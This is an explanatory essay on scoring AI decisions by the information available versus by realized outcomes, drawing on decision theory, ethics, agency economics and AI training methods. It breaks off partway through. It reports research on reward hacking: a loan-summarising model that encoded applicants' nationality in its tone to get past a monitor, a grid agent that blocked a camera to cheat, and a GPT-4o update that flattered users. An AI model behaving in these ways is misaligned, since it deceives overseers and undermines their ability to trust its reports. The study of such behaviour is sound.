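# Judging AI Decisions by Available Information or by Realized Outcomes

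## What is being scored: a decision, its information and its result

When an AI system gives advice or acts under uncertainty, it must choose before the result is known. An evaluator, the person or model that scores the system, can rate the choice by its prospects given what the system could have known at the time, or can rate what then happened. People have long had the same dispute about human decisions. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, a study by the psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988), opens with a passage from 1662 in which Antoine Arnauld complained that people condemn the habit of judging an act by its outcome but seldom avoid it. The choice of standard has an extra consequence for AI systems, because developers use scores to shape how the systems behave.

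### Two shipments

A trader asks an AI assistant which of two shipments to buy. Shipment A earns 1 unit for certain. Shipment B earns 10 units with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The units measure value to the trader, so they already account for any dislike of risk.

The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. It is 1 for A and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 for B. B is the better bet, even though it leaves the trader worse off than A would four times in five. *Regret* is the expected value of the best action available at the time minus the expected value of the chosen action. Recommending B therefore has a regret of 0, and recommending A has a regret of 1.

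An expected value depends on the information used to calculate it. The *available information* is what the assistant knew, or could reasonably have found out, when it chose. Suppose B's port had already closed and one quick search would have found the notice. Given the notice, B is worth nothing, so an assistant that recommended B without searching gave poor advice, even though B scored better on its own figures. If the port instead closed without warning a week after the recommendation, the closure would not make the advice any worse.

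Baron and Hershey sort information by whether only the decision-maker has it, only the evaluator has it, or both do. In the shipment example, both know the odds, but only the evaluator knows the result. In real cases, though, the evaluator often has to guess what the decision-maker knew.

The *realized outcome* is what happened, which for B is either 10 or 0. *Luck*, in this example, is the realized outcome minus the expected value, so it is +8 when B yields 10 and −2 when B yields 0. Over many repetitions, it averages zero (0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0). *Variance* measures the spread of results that the same decision would produce if repeated. It is the average of the squared luck, which is 0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 4 = 16 for B and 0 for A. The square root of B's variance, 4, is the typical distance of a single B result from its expected value. The two options differ in expected value by only 1, so a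 single result is very weak evidence of which recommendation was better.

An *ex ante score* measures the decision's expected value given the information available when the assistant made it, so B always scores 2. An *ex post score* measures the value of the realized outcome, so B scores 10 or 0.

### Good decisions with bad results

Decisions and results can combine in four ways. The statistician Mark Otto names each combination in *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), and the table below applies his names to the shipments. Since A always earns 1, results in the table are good or bad relative to what the other shipment would have earned.

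| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision: recommend B | Deserved win: B pays 10 (1 time in 5) | Bad beat: B pays 0 (4 times in 5) |
| Bad decision: recommend A | Dumb luck: A pays 1, B would have paid 0 (4 times in 5) | Just deserts: A pays 1, B would have paid 10 (1 time in 5) |

If an evaluator looks only at results, the assistant that recommends A will win approval four times in five, and the assistant that recommends B one time in five. Poker players call this way of judging "resulting", and psychologists call it outcome bias when people rate the same decision, made on the same information, higher or lower because of how it turned out.

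A good decision here means the one with the higher expected value, even if it usually loses. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) gets this slightly wrong when it describes the correct decision in poker as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. Applied to the shipments, that rule picks A because A beats B four times in five, but it ignores how much each option wins.

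In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) use a similar four-cell table to compare a model's prediction of whether its action will succeed, made before any feedback, with what happened. The cells are confident success, overconfident failure, underconfident success and aware failure. The scheme fits gambles badly. Suppose an assistant correctly recommends B and correctly predicts that B will probably earn nothing. The case counts as aware failure, which they gloss as "calibrated incompetence", if B earns nothing, and as underconfident success if B pays. The scheme makes sense for science questions, one of the tasks they used, because expecting to fail there usually means that the model does not know the answer.

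### How feedback trains an AI system

Most AI assistants run on language models, programs that first learn to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard three-step recipe for turning such a program into an assistant. In the first step, developers train the model further on well-written examples of questions and answers, so that it responds to a request instead of just continuing the text.

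Next, developers collect judgments of the model's answers. An evaluator may rate a single answer, for instance from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), or give it a thumbs up or down. More often, the evaluator sees two answers to the same request and marks which is better, and sometimes by how much. For the shipment question, one answer might recommend A and the other B. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes any answer and returns a single number, the *reward*. The reward is higher for answers with the features that evaluators preferred.

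In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If answers recommending A keep scoring higher, the assistant will recommend A more often, whether or not it understands why those answers scored well.

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check. The assistant attempts each question several times, the algorithm makes responses like those that passed more likely, and the cycle repeats. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

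The recipe doesn't specify what the evaluator is comparing. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) write that researchers who learn rewards from comparisons have nearly always assumed that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour collected more reward. Under that assumption, people would prefer buying a lottery ticket that happened to win over sensibly not buying one. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or the desirability of its outcome, and that their training and the design of the rating screen influence which they judge. Their own human comparisons came from a task with no element of chance, so this remains a conjecture for gambles. Still, an instruction to "pick the better answer" seems very unlikely to settle whether two people looking at the shipments should judge the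 decision or its outcome.

### When the evaluator sees the result

Evaluators usually judge an answer right after reading it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, stress that this makes the judgment a forecast, because anyone rating the shipment advice at that point has to predict how the purchase will go. They propose delaying feedback until a simulated user has acted on the advice and a language model has generated a plausible consequence, such as whether a television turns out to have the resolution the shopper needed. The evaluator then sees a result before judging, although that result is invented.

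Other developers score a model's forecasts after the outcome is known. In the training system described in *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model receives questions at 20:00 about events due to resolve the next day, searches the web, and states a probability for each. One example asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a given date will fall between 84 and 85°F. The system stores the whole attempt with the reward left blank. At 20:30 the following day, it looks up what happened, fills in the rewards and updates the model. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes the same general approach of scoring forecasts against real events once they resolve. Han and colleagues contrast their method with one that grades the forecasting process against a written rubric, which needs no result.

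When the reward depends only on the result, the reasoning behind a choice doesn't affect it. Zhang and colleagues observe that, under the usual methods, two attempts with the same outcome receive the same update even if one was a confident success and the other a lucky guess. When B yields 10, an assistant that calculated B's expected value receives the same reward as one that picked B because it came last in the list.

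An evaluator who scores a decision before seeing its result cannot use that result as the standard. After seeing it, the evaluator can either score by the result or try to rate the decision alone, though people and models may not fully succeed at ignoring what they know.

### Three jobs for a score

Scores do at least three jobs, and a standard that suits one of them may not suit another.

One job is to teach, as in the recipe above, where a score matters for the behaviour it makes more or less likely.

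Another purpose of scoring is to rank systems, so that developers know which model to release and customers know which to buy. Rankings of AI agents in business settings often rest on realized outcomes. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues) scores its simulated trading purely on realized performance, such as returns, because language models acting as judges gave unstable marks. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) puts models in charge of buying produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days and ranks them by profit. Each of 16 models played 18 scenarios three times, and only three models made more on average than a simple buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter.

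Averaging of this kind makes results usable for ranking. With one shipment, an assistant that recommends B out-earns one that recommends A only 20% of the time. If shipments succeed or fail independently, the figure rises to 67% with five shipments and to above 99% with a hundred. Over many shipments, the ex ante and ex post scores will usually rank these two assistants in the same order.

Even then, a realized score needs a reference point. Bansal and colleagues give two. A scripted expert using only what a buyer could see made $10,795, and a program with full knowledge of the future made $16,923. A buyer without foresight could not close all of that gap. The shipment example has a similar gap. Someone who knew the future would take B when it was going to pay and A otherwise, earning 2.8 on average, while the best average anyone can earn knowing only the stated odds is 2.

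Developers sometimes use the same kind of score to train models and to rank them, which makes it hard to catch a fault that raises the score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI also checks such ratings when it tests a candidate model on a small share of users. The test results looked good and OpenAI released the update, but within days it withdrew it because the model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI thinks the user ratings probably contributed to this behavior.

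The remaining job is to assign blame, and with it punishment or compensation, when a decision does harm. The evaluator usually has only one case, so there are no results to average. Baron and Hershey hold that the result is irrelevant to the quality of a decision once the evaluator knows everything the decision-maker knew. But they accept that it generally makes sense to punish people more severely for worse consequences, partly because it is hard to establish what someone knew and the severity of the harm is evidence of how negligent they were. Someone could therefore rate the advice to buy B as sound and still think the adviser should bear part of the loss.

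### Three positions

Supporters of the ex ante score would score a decision by its expected value given the available information. In the words of the decision theorist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, the score "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Supporters of the ex post score would use the value of what actually happened. The counterpart in ethics is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* calls actual consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its actual consequences, whatever anyone foresaw or could have foreseen. Supporters of a *luck-adjusted score* would start from the realized outcome and subtract an estimate of the effect of chance.

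Knox and colleagues give a formula for that subtraction. The effect of chance on a step is the reward received, plus the value of the position reached, minus the expected value of the action taken. No steps follow the shipment, so the position reached has a value of 0, and the effect of chance for B is +8 or −2. Subtracting this from the reward of 10 or 0 leaves 2 either way, which is the ex ante score. The two standards agree here because the evaluator knows all the odds. Usually an evaluator knows only some of them, perhaps how often storms delay ships on the route but not how buyers at the port behave. The luck-adjusted score would then correct for the storms but still vary with what the buyers did.

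## The case for scoring a decision by the information available

A decision-maker should be able to follow a standard when choosing. They can follow "Recommend the shipment with the higher expected value," at least when someone can estimate the odds, but not "Recommend whichever shipment will earn more," because nobody can tell which shipment that is until it is too late to choose. This argument from guidance is the main support for the ex ante score, and it is separate from the claim that people deserve blame only for what they control.

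In a well-known medical example, a doctor knows for certain that the sensible choice will not give the best result. Supporters of the ex post score therefore cannot defend it by saying that the best result is still the right aim and that a decision-maker who lacks some of the facts just doesn't know whether a given choice achieves it.

### The safe drug and the miners

*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) describes a doctor, Jill, who can give her patient John one of three drugs. One is safe and will help him a good deal without curing him. Of the other two, X and Y, one will cure him completely and the other will do terrible harm, and Jill has no way to tell which is which. Suppose, for illustration, that the safe drug is worth 80, the cure 100 and the harmful drug 0.

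| | Value if X is the cure | Value if Y is the cure | Expected value | Average shortfall from the best drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Drug X | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Drug Y | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Jill should clearly give the safe drug, even though she knows when she prescribes it that one of the other drugs is certain to be better by 20. An evaluator who later checks whether she gave the best drug would always fail her for choosing the safe one, but would pass her half the time for choosing X. A doctor who cared about passing would therefore gamble with John's health by prescribing X.

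That result depends on how the evaluator uses the outcome. If the evaluator records the value of what happened, the safe drug scores 80 every time and X averages 50, so the safe drug also has the higher ex post score over many patients. The example is therefore a strong objection to judging a choice by whether it was the best in hindsight, but a much weaker one to averaging realized values.

Donald Regan and Derek Parfit described a case with the same structure. Ten miners are together in either the east or the west shaft of a mine, with equal odds, and water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live. If they block the empty one, all the water flows to the miners and all ten die. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and kills one miner. Blocking neither saves nine for certain, while blocking one shaft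 saves five on average.

The case also produces a puzzle in logic. The rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But it sounds true that if the miners are in the east shaft, the rescuers ought to block the east shaft, and likewise for the west. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of them. In *The Case of the Miners*, Andrić explains that Kolodny and MacFarlane escape the contradiction by giving up modus ponens, the rule that lets people infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". Andrić keeps the rule and rejects the two "if" statements, at least on the reading that produces the contradiction. This seems to give up much less. "If they are in the east shaft, block the east shaft" is good advice for rescuers who know where the miners are, and these rescuers don't know.

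### What the facts favour and what the evidence favours

Many philosophers respond to these cases by separating two senses of "ought". In the *fact-relative* sense, what someone ought to do depends on all the facts, including any they couldn't know. In the *evidence-relative* sense, it depends on the evidence they have. If X is the cure, Jill ought to give X in the fact-relative sense and the safe drug in the evidence-relative sense.

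Parfit, who used these terms, also distinguished a *belief-relative* sense, which depends on what the person believes, however carelessly they formed that belief. An ex ante score depends on the evidence, not on the assistant's belief, so a sincere belief in shipment B doesn't excuse the assistant that never searched for the port notice.

*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) assigns different roles to the two main senses of "ought." The fact-relative sense identifies what an ideal observer would hope someone chooses. The evidence-relative sense identifies the sensible choice, and a person who departs from it shows some failure as an agent. On this account, an evaluator who wants to know how well an assistant decides should use the evidence-relative sense. If X would have cured John, giving him the safe drug is unfortunate, but it reveals no fault in the prescriber.

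The miners case casts doubt on the view that the fact-relative "ought" takes priority over evidence as soon as people know something about it. The rescuers know that blocking neither shaft is wrong in the fact-relative sense, but they should still do it. *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* goes further, arguing that fact-relative "oughts" are not the more authoritative guide even for people who know what those "oughts" are.

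### Zimmerman's argument and its critics

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman objects to distinguishing several senses of "ought". Suppose one drug is in fact best, Jill believes a second is best, and the evidence available to her supports a third. She asks a well-informed adviser what she ought to do, and the adviser names a different drug for each sense. Jill can give only one, so her question is still unanswered. Zimmerman thinks she is asking about the one sense that concerns a morally conscientious person, and that the evidence available to her determines what she ought to do in that sense. He calls this the Prospective View.

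Zimmerman's first formulation is that people ought to do whatever is *probably* the best option. Jackson's case defeats that version, because the safe drug has no chance of being the best option and each risky drug has a 50% chance. *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith, 2011) sets out the developed version, which tells people to choose the option with the greatest *expectable value*. This is expected value based on the person's own evidence, with an allowance for uncertainty about how much each result matters. Zimmerman assigns 50 to a complete cure, −100 to death, 40 to a partial cure and 0 to permanent illness. The safe drug then has an expectable value of 40, and each risky drug has 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25.

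His argument against the fact-based view runs as follows:

1. A conscientious Jill would give the safe drug.
2. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong overall.
3. If the facts determine what is wrong, giving the safe drug is wrong, and Jill knows it.

So the facts alone do not determine what is wrong.

Peter Graham, who holds that they do, rejects step 2. He argues that a conscientious person balances doing what is obligatory against avoiding the worst wrongs, and so can knowingly commit a small wrong to avoid risking a terrible one. Jill knows that giving John the safe drug wrongs him slightly, but she gives it because giving him X might wrong him gravely.

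The drug case can test this. Suppose the gravity of a wrong is how far the chosen drug falls short of the best one. The safe drug always falls short by 20, and X falls short by either 0 or 100, for an average of 50. Graham's doctor therefore gives the safe drug, which is the right answer. But an option's average shortfall is the average value of the best drug minus the option's own expected value, which is 100 − 80 for the safe drug and 100 − 50 for X. The 100 is the same for every option, so the option with the smallest average shortfall also has the highest expected value. On this measure, Graham's doctor and Zimmerman's doctor will always prescribe the same drug. Zimmerman has complained that Graham's position differs from his own only in terminology.

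If Graham gave grave wrongs extra weight, the conscientious choice could differ from the one with the highest expected value. He would then have to explain why Jill should accept a lower expected value when the values already reflect how bad each result is. Without such a weighting, the disagreement makes little difference to scores. Graham would call the prescription wrong and the doctor conscientious, and a developer training a medical assistant would want it to prescribe what the conscientious doctor does.

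Smith also attacks step 2. Suppose Jill has evidence that makes it 99.98% likely that the facts determine what is wrong. She then thinks that giving the safe drug is almost certainly wrong, but she should still give it, even if the figure rises to 99.998%. Smith sees no reason why a conscientious person could do what she thinks is almost certainly wrong but never what she is certain is wrong.

She then uses the argument against Zimmerman's own view. A doctor, Harry, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or give one of two treatments. The worst possible result is −30 without treatment, and −110 or −160 with treatment, since each treatment could cost the patient the use of a hand. Harry has no probabilities, but a reliable senior colleague tells him that leaving the tremor untreated does not have the greatest expectable value. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would leave it untreated anyway.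 If so, he knowingly does what the Prospective View counts as wrong, and Zimmerman's reasoning would replace that view with minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Smith doesn't endorse minimax either. She concludes that an argument of this form can't establish any view.

Harry's case is a weaker objection than it looks. Smith makes the colleague's statement plausible by imagining that the colleague has figures on which doing nothing has an expectable value of −24 and one of the treatments has a value of 7. Harry doesn't have those figures. He knows that some treatment is better than doing nothing on the colleague's evidence, but not which one. On his own evidence, doing nothing may well be the best choice, just as the safe drug is for Jill. The objection about near-certainty is harder to answer, and Zimmerman probably hasn't shown that "ought" has only one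 sense. But evaluators don't need that conclusion, because even if "ought" has two senses, only the evidence-relative one measures how well someone decided with the information they had.

The argument from guidance has a limit, because an ex ante standard is easier to follow than an ex post one but sometimes nobody can follow it in full. Some utilitarians switch from actual to expected utility because critics say that nobody can apply a theory about actual results. Feldman uses Jackson's example to argue that the switch does not answer these critics, because working out every option, its possible results and their probabilities is often impractical too. Zimmerman (2006), in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, concedes that there may be no very helpful answer for someone who asks what to do when they don't know what they ought to do.

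### How decision analysts grade decisions

Decision analysis is built on this separation between decisions and results. Analysts list the options, estimate the probability and value of each option's possible results, and calculate which option is best. INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute to Ronald Howard, describes him as a founder of the field. Howard, who taught at Stanford, warned audiences not to confuse the quality of an outcome with the quality of the decision.

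To grade a decision without using its result, analysts check its parts. Those in Howard's tradition usually list six: how the decision-maker framed the problem, what they valued, which alternatives they considered, what information they gathered, how they reasoned, and whether they were committed to acting. The Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain* compares such parts to links in a chain, with the decision only as strong as the weakest link. Excellent reasoning therefore can't make up for failing to look for alternatives.

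The National Academies, in their guide for transport officials, judge a decision by whether it fits the facts, whether it fits the organisation's values, whether it is practical, and whether the organisation can adapt it as circumstances change. They also mention a pragmatic motive: officials want their decisions to hold up if legislators, journalists or employees examine them later.

Grading the reasoning behind a decision differs from giving the decision an ex ante score. Suppose shipment B has the higher expected value, and an assistant recommends it because it comes last in the list. The assistant gets a perfect ex ante score, but a decision analyst would fail its reasoning. Grading the process catches lucky guesses that an ex ante score misses, but it also gives the decision-maker a reason to look diligent, and a tidy analysis can still reach the wrong answer.

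The case for scoring a decision by the information available ultimately relies on results too. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* defends good process partly on the grounds that consistently better decisions lead, on average, to better outcomes. That is an empirical claim, and unless someone occasionally checks it against outcomes, graders could keep rewarding habits that don't help.

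### Rewarding AI systems for steps approved in advance

Developers can apply the same idea in training by having an overseer judge each step an AI system takes and basing the system's reward on that judgment instead of on later results. Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, and the research group Ought urged developers in 2022 to supervise process rather than outcomes. Teams led by Jonathan Uesato in 2022 and Hunter Lightman in 2023 tested feedback on individual steps of models' mathematical reasoning.

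Rewarding a model at each step doesn't by itself remove the influence of results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it. A model trained this way learns steps that look good to the overseer and also lead to a high final score, even by a route the overseer would reject.

Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two training rules differ in what counts towards the score of a step:

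- Ordinary reinforcement learning: the immediate reward plus all later rewards.
- MONA: the immediate reward plus *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects.

The overseer can spend a long time on the estimate, and could even commission research, but must not use what happened after the step. The model can still learn to consider the distant future when it acts, because it can learn this from the overseer's foresight instead of from results.

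Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA with an ideal overseer produces the best possible behaviour as measured by total reward. In that proof, the overseer's approval equals the total future reward expected if the model acts as well as possible from then on. Adding the immediate reward gives exactly the expected value of the action, so ideal MONA trains on a perfect ex ante score. They also prove that if the approval instead reflects how well an ordinary expert could expect to do from then on, the model will do at least as well as that expert.

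MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It targets hacks that need several steps, none of them enough alone. In one experiment, a language model summarized invented applications for a $5,000 loan. It was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and then it accepted or rejected each application from the summary alone. A decision that matched the label earned +1 and any other earned −1. The researchers set the labels so that nationality always predicted them, while the applicant's cash flow predicted them 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

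The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, and the MONA model scored roughly 0.4. A second model, which checked the summaries for references to nationality, found almost nothing to penalise in either model's summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply and the MONA model's stayed about the same. The ordinary model had learned to pass on nationality through its tone. Its summary was favourable for a Welsh teacher who earned $355 more than she spent, but for an English teacher with identical finances it stressed how little money she had left.

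The penalty does not seem to explain the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still used tone. They suspect that the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training.

This argument for ex ante scoring differs from the one in the drug case, where the problem with results is luck, which averaging over many patients removes. The loan model did well on average over many applications because the final reward measured the wrong thing and the model found a way to exploit it, so more data would not have helped. Using results indirectly did not help either. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals came back. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer,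 which conflicts with proposals to give evaluators feedback in hindsight.

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because the model won't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't see. An example from the MONA paper is the 37th move in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, but it turned out to be brilliant. Go has an exact definition of winning, so training on results is safe there, and MONA would lose good moves without making training safer.

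MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as telling a user what they want to hear, and the model still has an incentive to make each step look better than it is. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought needed only better monitoring. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably.

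A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), has begun to test what happens when the overseer is imperfect. It uses a small grid game from the original experiments, in which an agent should push one box into a hole and a camera ends the game when it detects the box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. In the original team's released data, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while the agent trained with MONA never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval learned from examples, using one model to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

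That is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. As he notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The 99.9% also has a caveat, because the original team calculated the approval behind it from a policy that already played the game as intended. For most tasks MONA is meant for, no overseer has such a policy.

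## The case for scoring a decision by what happened

A trader who buys shipment B wants the 10 units. The expected value of 2 matters only as a guide to what such purchases tend to yield, so it seems natural to score the advice by what the trader ended up with. Some philosophers go further and hold that an act is right only because of its results.

Two other arguments for the ex post score don't depend on that view. Evaluators often can't see what a decision-maker knew or how hard they tried, and the result is evidence of both. An AI system can also persuade an evaluator to be too optimistic about its advice, which is much harder to do once the evaluator has seen the results.

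### Right acts and sensible acts

G. E. Moore defended actual consequentialism in *Ethics* (1912), holding that an act is right if nothing else the person could have done would have turned out better. He accepted the odd implication that someone can deserve strong condemnation for doing what was in fact right. A poisoner whose poison happens to cure the victim would be an example.

J. J. C. Smart later used different words for the two judgments, *right* for the fact-relative judgment and *rational* for the evidence-relative one. He imagined someone who dives into a river in 1938 to save a drowning stranger, who turns out to be Hitler. The rescue was wrong in Smart's sense, but it was rational, and people should continue to praise rescues.

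An actual consequentialist can use these two words to accept most of the case for the ex ante score. Jill's choice of the safe drug was rational if rationality depends on expected value rather than on the chance of picking the best drug.

The view does support checking ex ante scores against results. An ex ante score depends on probabilities that someone has to supply. If an evaluator thinks that storms sink one ship in fifty when they sink one in ten, every score for a sea shipment will be too high. The evaluator can find the mistake by checking a record of sunk ships, but not by scoring more decisions the same way.

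Moore's standard is also hard to apply, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If B sailed anyway with someone else's goods, a trader who bought A can find out what B would have earned, but nobody can find out how John would have done on a different drug. An ex post score usually leaves out the comparison and records only the value of what happened. An evaluator can observe that value, but it doesn't show whether another option would have been much better.

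### Results as evidence of what nobody saw

In Baron and Hershey's experiments, the raters had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the result. Evaluators outside a laboratory rarely know that much. Hershey and Baron (1992) later asked, in *Judgment by outcomes*, when judging by results is justified. According to Lipshitz's (1995) reply, also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they objected that earlier research had not shown such judgments to be a bias.

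Outcomes can help an evaluator judge a decision when the evaluator can't see how it was made. Suppose an evaluator learns that a shipment lost money but can't see whether the assistant searched for port notices before recommending it. Of 100 assistants, 80 search and 20 don't. Recommendations lose money 10% of the time if the assistant searched and 40% if it didn't, so 8 assistants in each group lose money. After a loss, the chance that the assistant skipped the search is 8 in 16, or 50%, up from 20%. After a success, it is 12 in 84, or about 14%. If each assistant either always or never searches, and losses are independent, two losses in a row raise the chance that the assistant never searches to 80%.

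The loss is informative only because careless assistants lose more often. If a sudden storm had ruined every shipment that week, careful and careless assistants would all have lost money, and the chance that this assistant was careless would have stayed at 20%. An evaluator who could read the search log would already know whether the assistant had searched and would learn nothing more about that from the result.

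Lipshitz replied that Hershey and Baron's criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning "if P then Q; Q; therefore P". Someone commits this fallacy if they reason that careless assistants tend to lose money, that this one lost money, and that it was therefore probably careless. The conclusion also depends on how common careless assistants are. If 5 assistants in 100 were careless instead of 20, an assistant that lost money would have only a 17% chance of being careless. But it is not a fallacy to raise one's estimate of that chance after a loss. The objection therefore limits how much an evaluator can conclude from one result, but it doesn't show that the result is irrelevant.

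One result doesn't go very far here. An evaluator who penalised every loss would penalise 8 careful assistants along with 8 careless ones.

### Paying for results when effort is hidden

Economists call the same problem *moral hazard*. It arises when one person acts on another's behalf and the other can't see what they do. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out how pay should then depend on results. An employer sees a payoff that depends on both a worker's effort and chance. The worker dislikes effort and dislikes risk. If the employer doesn't mind risk, the best pay scheme satisfies this equation for each possible result:

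1 / (value to the worker of a little more money) = λ + μ × L

Here L is the proportional increase in the probability of that result when the worker tries slightly harder. λ sets the general level of pay, and μ, which Holmstrom proves is positive, sets how strongly pay responds to results. Extra money is worth less to someone who already has more, so a larger right-hand side means higher pay. The worker gets a bonus for results that effort makes more likely and a penalty for results that effort makes less likely. L corresponds to the gap between the 10% and 40% loss rates in the shipping example.

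Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average. If the employer could observe effort, the repairman would receive a fixed 1/4 and the machine would run for an average of 1 unit of time. When the employer sees only how long the machine ran, pay starts at 1/16 for an immediate breakdown and rises with running time, and the repairman works only hard enough for an average of 1/2. Paying by results leaves both sides somewhat worse off because the repairman bears some of the luck, but a fixed wage would give the repairman no reason to work at all.

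Holmstrom admits that calling the result a signal of effort is "not quite accurate". An employer who knows the pay scheme and the repairman's preferences can already work out how hard he will try, so the employer learns nothing new about his effort from an early breakdown. The employer still has to dock his pay, because a repairman who expected leniency would slack off. A penalty for a bad result can therefore be a good incentive even when everyone knows the repairman did nothing wrong. This argument supports using penalties to teach and deter, but not reading them as verdicts on the decision.

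#### When more information should count

The paper's main result is now called the informativeness principle. Suppose the employer can observe some further signal *y* besides the result *x*. The signal can make both sides better off if and only if it adds something to what *x* already reveals about effort *a*. It adds nothing when the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

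Effort then appears only alongside *x*, so anyone who knows *x* can ignore *y*. If the probability doesn't split this way, even a very noisy signal is worth using, provided it costs nothing.

The principle supports keeping results in a score when the evaluator has seen only part of how the decision-maker worked. It also supports using information about luck. In Holmstrom's example, a natural disaster destroys a crop. The harvest is then no evidence of how hard the farm workers tried, so their pay should fall by no more than their ordinary share of the risk.

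Even when an employer knows that bad luck caused a breakdown, the rest of the result is still relevant to the repairman's pay. Suppose a part outside the repairman's control can also fail, and the employer can tell which part broke. For the same running time, the repairman should earn more if it was that part. But pay should still rise with running time when that part fails, because a long run before the failure is evidence that the repairman's own parts were in good order.

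Holmstrom also describes using results to save work by investigating only when they are bad. In the shipping example, an evaluator could open the search log after each loss. The evaluator would read 16 logs instead of 100 and clear the 8 careful assistants who were unlucky, but would miss 12 of the 20 careless ones because their shipments made money. Holmstrom notes that checking at random can also work well, and a few random checks would catch some of those 12.

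It's doubtful how much of this carries over to AI training. Paying by results is costly because workers dislike risk, and Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the worker is indifferent to risk. Such a worker could receive the whole payoff, minus a fixed fee, and would then choose the option with the highest expected value. A training algorithm that maximises average reward resembles that worker. So the theory gives developers a reason to reward results directly, as long as the reward measures what they care about.

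#### Executives paid for luck

*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that the principle has influenced research on pay, insurance and regulation, and describes tests of whether companies leave informative signals out of executives' contracts. Oil companies are the standard example. When the oil price rises, nearly all of them do well, whoever runs them, so a board that wants to reward good management should compare its company with others in the industry. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* observes that chief executives' bonuses often don't depend on this comparison.

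In 2001, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether executives are paid for luck. They isolated changes in company performance that executives could not have caused, including those due to oil prices, and found that executives' pay rose about as much for a dollar of company gains from luck as for any other dollar of gains. The effect was weaker at companies with a large shareholder on the board, which suggests that some executives received the money because nobody was overseeing their pay. A more innocent explanation for part of the effect is that a boom also raises what rival firms would offer the same executive.

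The argument that results are evidence of how good a decision was can't justify rewarding an oil executive for the oil price, because the price is public and any board could have allowed for it. People with good reason to use results as evidence may end up rewarding the raw results, even when the information needed to correct those results is readily available.

### Evaluators whom the system can sway

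People who evaluate human work usually worry about missing information, but those who evaluate AI advice also have to worry that their information may come from the system they are evaluating. For example, a shopper who rates a chatbot right after getting its advice is rating an expectation that the chatbot has shaped.

Liang and colleagues designed RLHS, short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, to remove the incentive this creates. They define two values for a conversation. Both average over the possible facts about the products, *s*, and both use EU(*s*), the utility the user can expect if the facts are *s* and they act as the conversation has inclined them to:

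- Foresight value: the sum over *s* of (the user's probability for *s* after the conversation) × EU(*s*)
- Hindsight value: the sum over *s* of (a world model's probability for *s*) × EU(*s*)

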